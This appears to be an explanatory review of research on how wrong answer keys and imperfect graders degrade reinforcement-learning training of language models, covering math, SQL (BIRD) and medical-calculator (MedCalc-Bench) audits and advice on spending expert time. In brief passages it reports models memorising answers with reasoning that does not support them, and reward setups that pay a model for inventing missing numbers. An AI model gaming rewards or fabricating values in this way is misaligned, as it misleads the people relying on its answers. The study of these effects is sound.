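The model trained on wrong keys still did better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a problem. The keys may not have taught it any mathematics. Zhu and Kang trained another copy by rewarding it whenever it put its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right, and that copy did as well or better. When given several attempts per problem, though, the model trained on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

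Training rewards were on average 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, so a developer who looked only at those rewards would have picked the dataset with the wrong keys. The rewards were higher because the wrong keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier and could easily repeat.

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. When all the keys are meant to be wrong, the reported loss on MATH-500 is either under 5% or about 9%, and right answers left among the "wrong" keys may account for much of that difference. At moderate error rates, the disagreement is partly about wording. Zhu and Kang found losses of 1.5% with a tenth of the keys wrong and a little over 3% on MATH-500 with half of them wrong, so one team could call a loss between those figures "close to clean" while the other calls it a measurable penalty. When Rahman and colleagues describe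 Qwen as tolerating 70% wrong keys, they mean that it kept improving, not that it matched a model trained on correct keys.

The results of Yang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Rahman and colleagues. Both studies used wrong answers that the model was likely to give, yet in the study by Yang and colleagues, 10% active errors left the model 6.3 points behind one trained with 10% inactive errors. One difference is that Yang and colleagues kept updating the wrong keys to match the model's latest mistakes. A wrong key in a real dataset stays the same, so it can become inactive if the model learns the right answer from related questions. Their experiment therefore probably overstates the harm from a fixed wrong key. They also used fewer than half as many questions as Rahman and colleagues.

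Tolerance of wrong keys also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on about a trillion extra tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, and Rahman and colleagues think this prior knowledge explains its tolerance. Llama earned nearly the same training rewards in maths however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. An AI judge often found that Llama's reasoning did not support its correct answers. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and 43,500 worked solutions. It could then learn even with 70% of the keys wrong, which it could not do after training on the worked solutions alone. Developers are most likely to pay experts for keys in subjects where the model has little prior knowledge and is therefore least able to tolerate the experts' mistakes.

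The kind of error can matter more than either. Zhu and Kang also replaced every key with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. Most such keys should be inactive, but the model finished 6.7% to 27.8% below its untrained accuracy, possibly because an attempt that happens to match the random number receives the largest advantage the algorithm can give, whatever reasoning led to it.

Changing the algorithm did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five improved versions of GRPO with half the keys wrong. One version was designed to correct for wrong rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. None of the five gained more than 2% on all the tests, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

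### The point at which training reverses

In January 2026, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when errors in marking merely slow a model down and when they make it worse. Their answer depends on one number:

J = share of right attempts that pass − share of wrong attempts that pass

If *p* is the model's share of wrong attempts at a question, then in the simplest version of their analysis it changes at the rate

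dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If a marker passes 80% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and wrong answers become rarer. By the researchers' estimate, training then takes roughly twice as long as with perfect marking but ends in the same place. If the marker passes 40% of right attempts and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and wrong answers take over. At exactly 0, the model has no reason to move either way.

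Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping marks at random. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of noise and several model families, and its results were also consistent with the idea that errors mainly affect how fast a model learns, as long as the marks remain informative.

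Unlike a mark flipped at random, a wrong key causes the same mistake every time the question comes up. Every right attempt at that question fails, and if a fifth of the wrong attempts match the key, J for the question is −0.2. A dataset with 95% correct keys therefore has a high average J, but training on the other 5% of questions still pushes the model toward wrong answers. Correct keys on similar questions may outweigh that push, but not if the 5% consists of every question about one superseded rule.

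The claim that more training makes up for errors also looks doubtful for fixed keys. When half of Zhu and Kang's keys were wrong, J was probably still positive on average, since right attempts passed about half the time and wrong ones less often. But on the harder competition problems, accuracy showed signs of collapse after 400 training steps, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving.

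Tests for computer code can be too lenient. If a test never tries an empty list, it passes programs that crash on empty lists along with programs that handle them. J is 0 for that fault, and training does nothing to remove it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false passes, unlike random ones, caused anything from a disappointing plateau to collapse. The damage in those experiments depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

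### A test on real human mistakes

Researchers deliberately introduced all the wrong keys described so far. Zhu and Kang also tested people's accidental mistakes in BIRD, a public dataset. Each BIRD task pairs a question in plain English with a query in the database language SQL that should retrieve the answer. This query serves as the key. Software runs both the model's query and the key, and the model earns the reward if the results match.

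Zhu and Kang drew 600 tasks at random from BIRD's training set. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty task, a second checked it independently, and they repeated this until the task passed. They brought in a third person for the two cases they could not settle. In total, they corrected 372 of the 600 tasks, or 62%.

They then trained two copies of each of five models, one on the original tasks and one on the corrected tasks. The models had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, far more than those in most of the other experiments. They tested the copies on 498 questions, 161 of which the company Arcwise had already corrected, so that mistakes in the test wouldn't distort the comparison. The copies trained on the original tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected tasks. The algorithm designed to correct for wrong rewards did not reliably help here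 either, and models trained with it were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate.

Although 62% of the tasks were faulty, the loss may have stayed at 6% to 12% because some faulty queries returned the right result by luck on the database in question and others returned something that no attempt ever matched. Part of the gain may have come from clearer conventions, because the faults in BIRD include ambiguous questions as well as plainly wrong queries. The result is still the best available evidence that ordinary human mistakes in answer keys make a large model worse.

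Audits of the answer keys in BIRD's development set, which is separate from its training set, have found error rates from 7% to just over 50%. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), who list these audits in *SALUS*, attribute the range to different methods and definitions of an error. They checked 200 random queries themselves and found 68 wrong, or 34%.

A second review by experts does not necessarily remove such errors. In November 2025, the team behind BIRD released a new version of the development set after a review led by five PhD students and engineers from industry. Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors they had identified remained. The reviewers may have missed them, or may have read some of the questions differently and seen nothing to correct.

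Zhou and colleagues built software to find suspicious keys. Several AI models from different companies each write a query for a task, and the software compares the structure and results of these queries with those of the stored query. It also checks the stored query against the wording of the question, since "how many" should usually lead to a count, and learns how reliable each model is on each kind of query. On 298 tasks that people had checked, the software scored 0.919 on a measure that combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A simple majority vote of four models scored 0.890, so a developer could get most of the benefit without the full method. Models can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine AI judges did, so a person should still decide whether a flagged key is wrong.

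### The medical calculator audit

MedCalc-Bench is a public set of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to read a patient's notes and work out a medical score, such as the risk of readmission to hospital. AI models helped make its labels, so the faulty ones are not purely human errors. GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 picked the relevant facts out of the notes, and Python scripts written by the dataset's creators calculated the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the labels in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) and found mistakes at every step. In one case GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. One of the scripts counted part of a coma score twice. Another question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, though the patient's was low.

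They reviewed the 1,047 test questions in three stages:

1. An AI model with web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro, examined each original label and how its makers had arrived at it. It did this five times per question and flagged the label if at least four of the five runs found a serious problem. It flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician looked at seven of these and agreed with all seven.
2. The same model, set up separately and without seeing the original label, worked out each score from the notes. It could search for the scoring rules and run code, and it could answer that the notes did not contain enough information. Ye and colleagues accepted a new label when at least four of five runs agreed, or when three agreed and another came very close. This gave them labels for 887 questions, of which 286 conflicted with the originals.
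3. Three physicians worked through 50 of the questions on which the old and new labels differed most. Each physician took the questions closest to their own field, and in most cases saw neither label.

The new labels agreed with the physicians on 37 of the 50 questions, and the original labels did on 10. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or have no computable answer. "At least" is a little too strong, because if a fifth of all the disputed original labels were right, as in the physicians' sample, the conflicts would account for faulty labels on about 22% of the test set. But the 160 questions on which the runs didn't agree may well contain many more errors.

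The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and the other with labels recomputed as in the second stage. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions the physicians had answered. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels reached 51.9%, which is 13.5 percentage points higher.

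The labels differed most on the physicians' questions, so the gain on ordinary questions should be smaller. It was 8.7 points on the 887 relabelled test questions, and even that may overstate the benefit of the new labels, because the same AI process produced the training labels and most of the test answers. On three related sets of medical questions, the gain was about 1 point. The main comparison used only 50 questions, so its 13.5-point gain is also less precise than the reported range of 10.6 to 16.6 suggests.

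The copy trained on the faulty labels still improved by more than 10 points, so a developer who compared it only with the untrained model would have called the training a success. The developer would have needed to compare it with the second copy to see how much the faulty labels had reduced the improvement.

### How to spend scarce expert time

The audit needed physicians for only 50 of 1,047 questions. Where a physician disagreed with the recomputed label, Ye and colleagues read the AI's reasoning. If the AI had misunderstood a scoring rule, they also corrected the other labels that depended on that rule. Developers can do the same with answer keys written by people if they group the keys by the rule or source they rely on and have an expert settle each rule once.

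Experts should work out the answer before seeing the stored key, as the physicians mostly did, and they need to be able to say that a question has no answer. When the notes lack a necessary test result but the key contains a number, GRPO rewards the model for inventing the number and penalises it for saying the information is missing. Some of the physicians' comments were about questions with several defensible answers, either because the notes covered weeks of treatment and no date was given for the score, or because guidelines differed. Those questions need rewriting because a new key alone won't fix them.

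The procedure has one serious gap because the physicians saw only questions on which the old and new labels disagreed, so they could not find mistakes common to both. The five runs used the same model and instructions, so a vote among them would not catch a rule that the model consistently misreads, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. At 15 minutes a question, a developer with 40 hours of expert time can check 160 keys. It might use 100 checks on the largest disagreements and 60 on random keys that nobody has questioned. If all 60 are right, the error rate among the unquestioned keys is probably below 5%.

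Before training begins, the developer can also have the model try each question 16 times to find the keys most likely to do harm. If one or two attempts match the key while most of the others agree on a different answer, an expert should check that key first, because training on it will teach the model either something valuable or an error. Keys that no attempt matches can wait, because for now the model learns nothing from them.

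Developers often discard questions where the model's answers always or never match the key, since those produce no advantages. If the keys are unchecked, this filter removes the inactive errors and keeps the active ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong and 40 of those are active. If the filter discards the 60 inactive ones and 300 questions with correct keys, 640 questions remain. The share of wrong keys falls from 10% to about 6%, but the model can learn from all 40 that remain.

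Yang and colleagues propose repairing keys automatically during training. They noticed that early in training a model improves about equally on questions with right and wrong keys, because what it learns from the right keys carries over to the other questions. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has usually been the most common so far. With half the keys wrong, the method raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones.

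The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong key. That holds when the model is more accurate on the subject than the person who made the error, but not when the model learned an outdated rule in pre-training and the expert supplied the new one. The method may then overwrite the correct key with the old answer, so a developer should exclude keys on recently changed rules from automatic repair.
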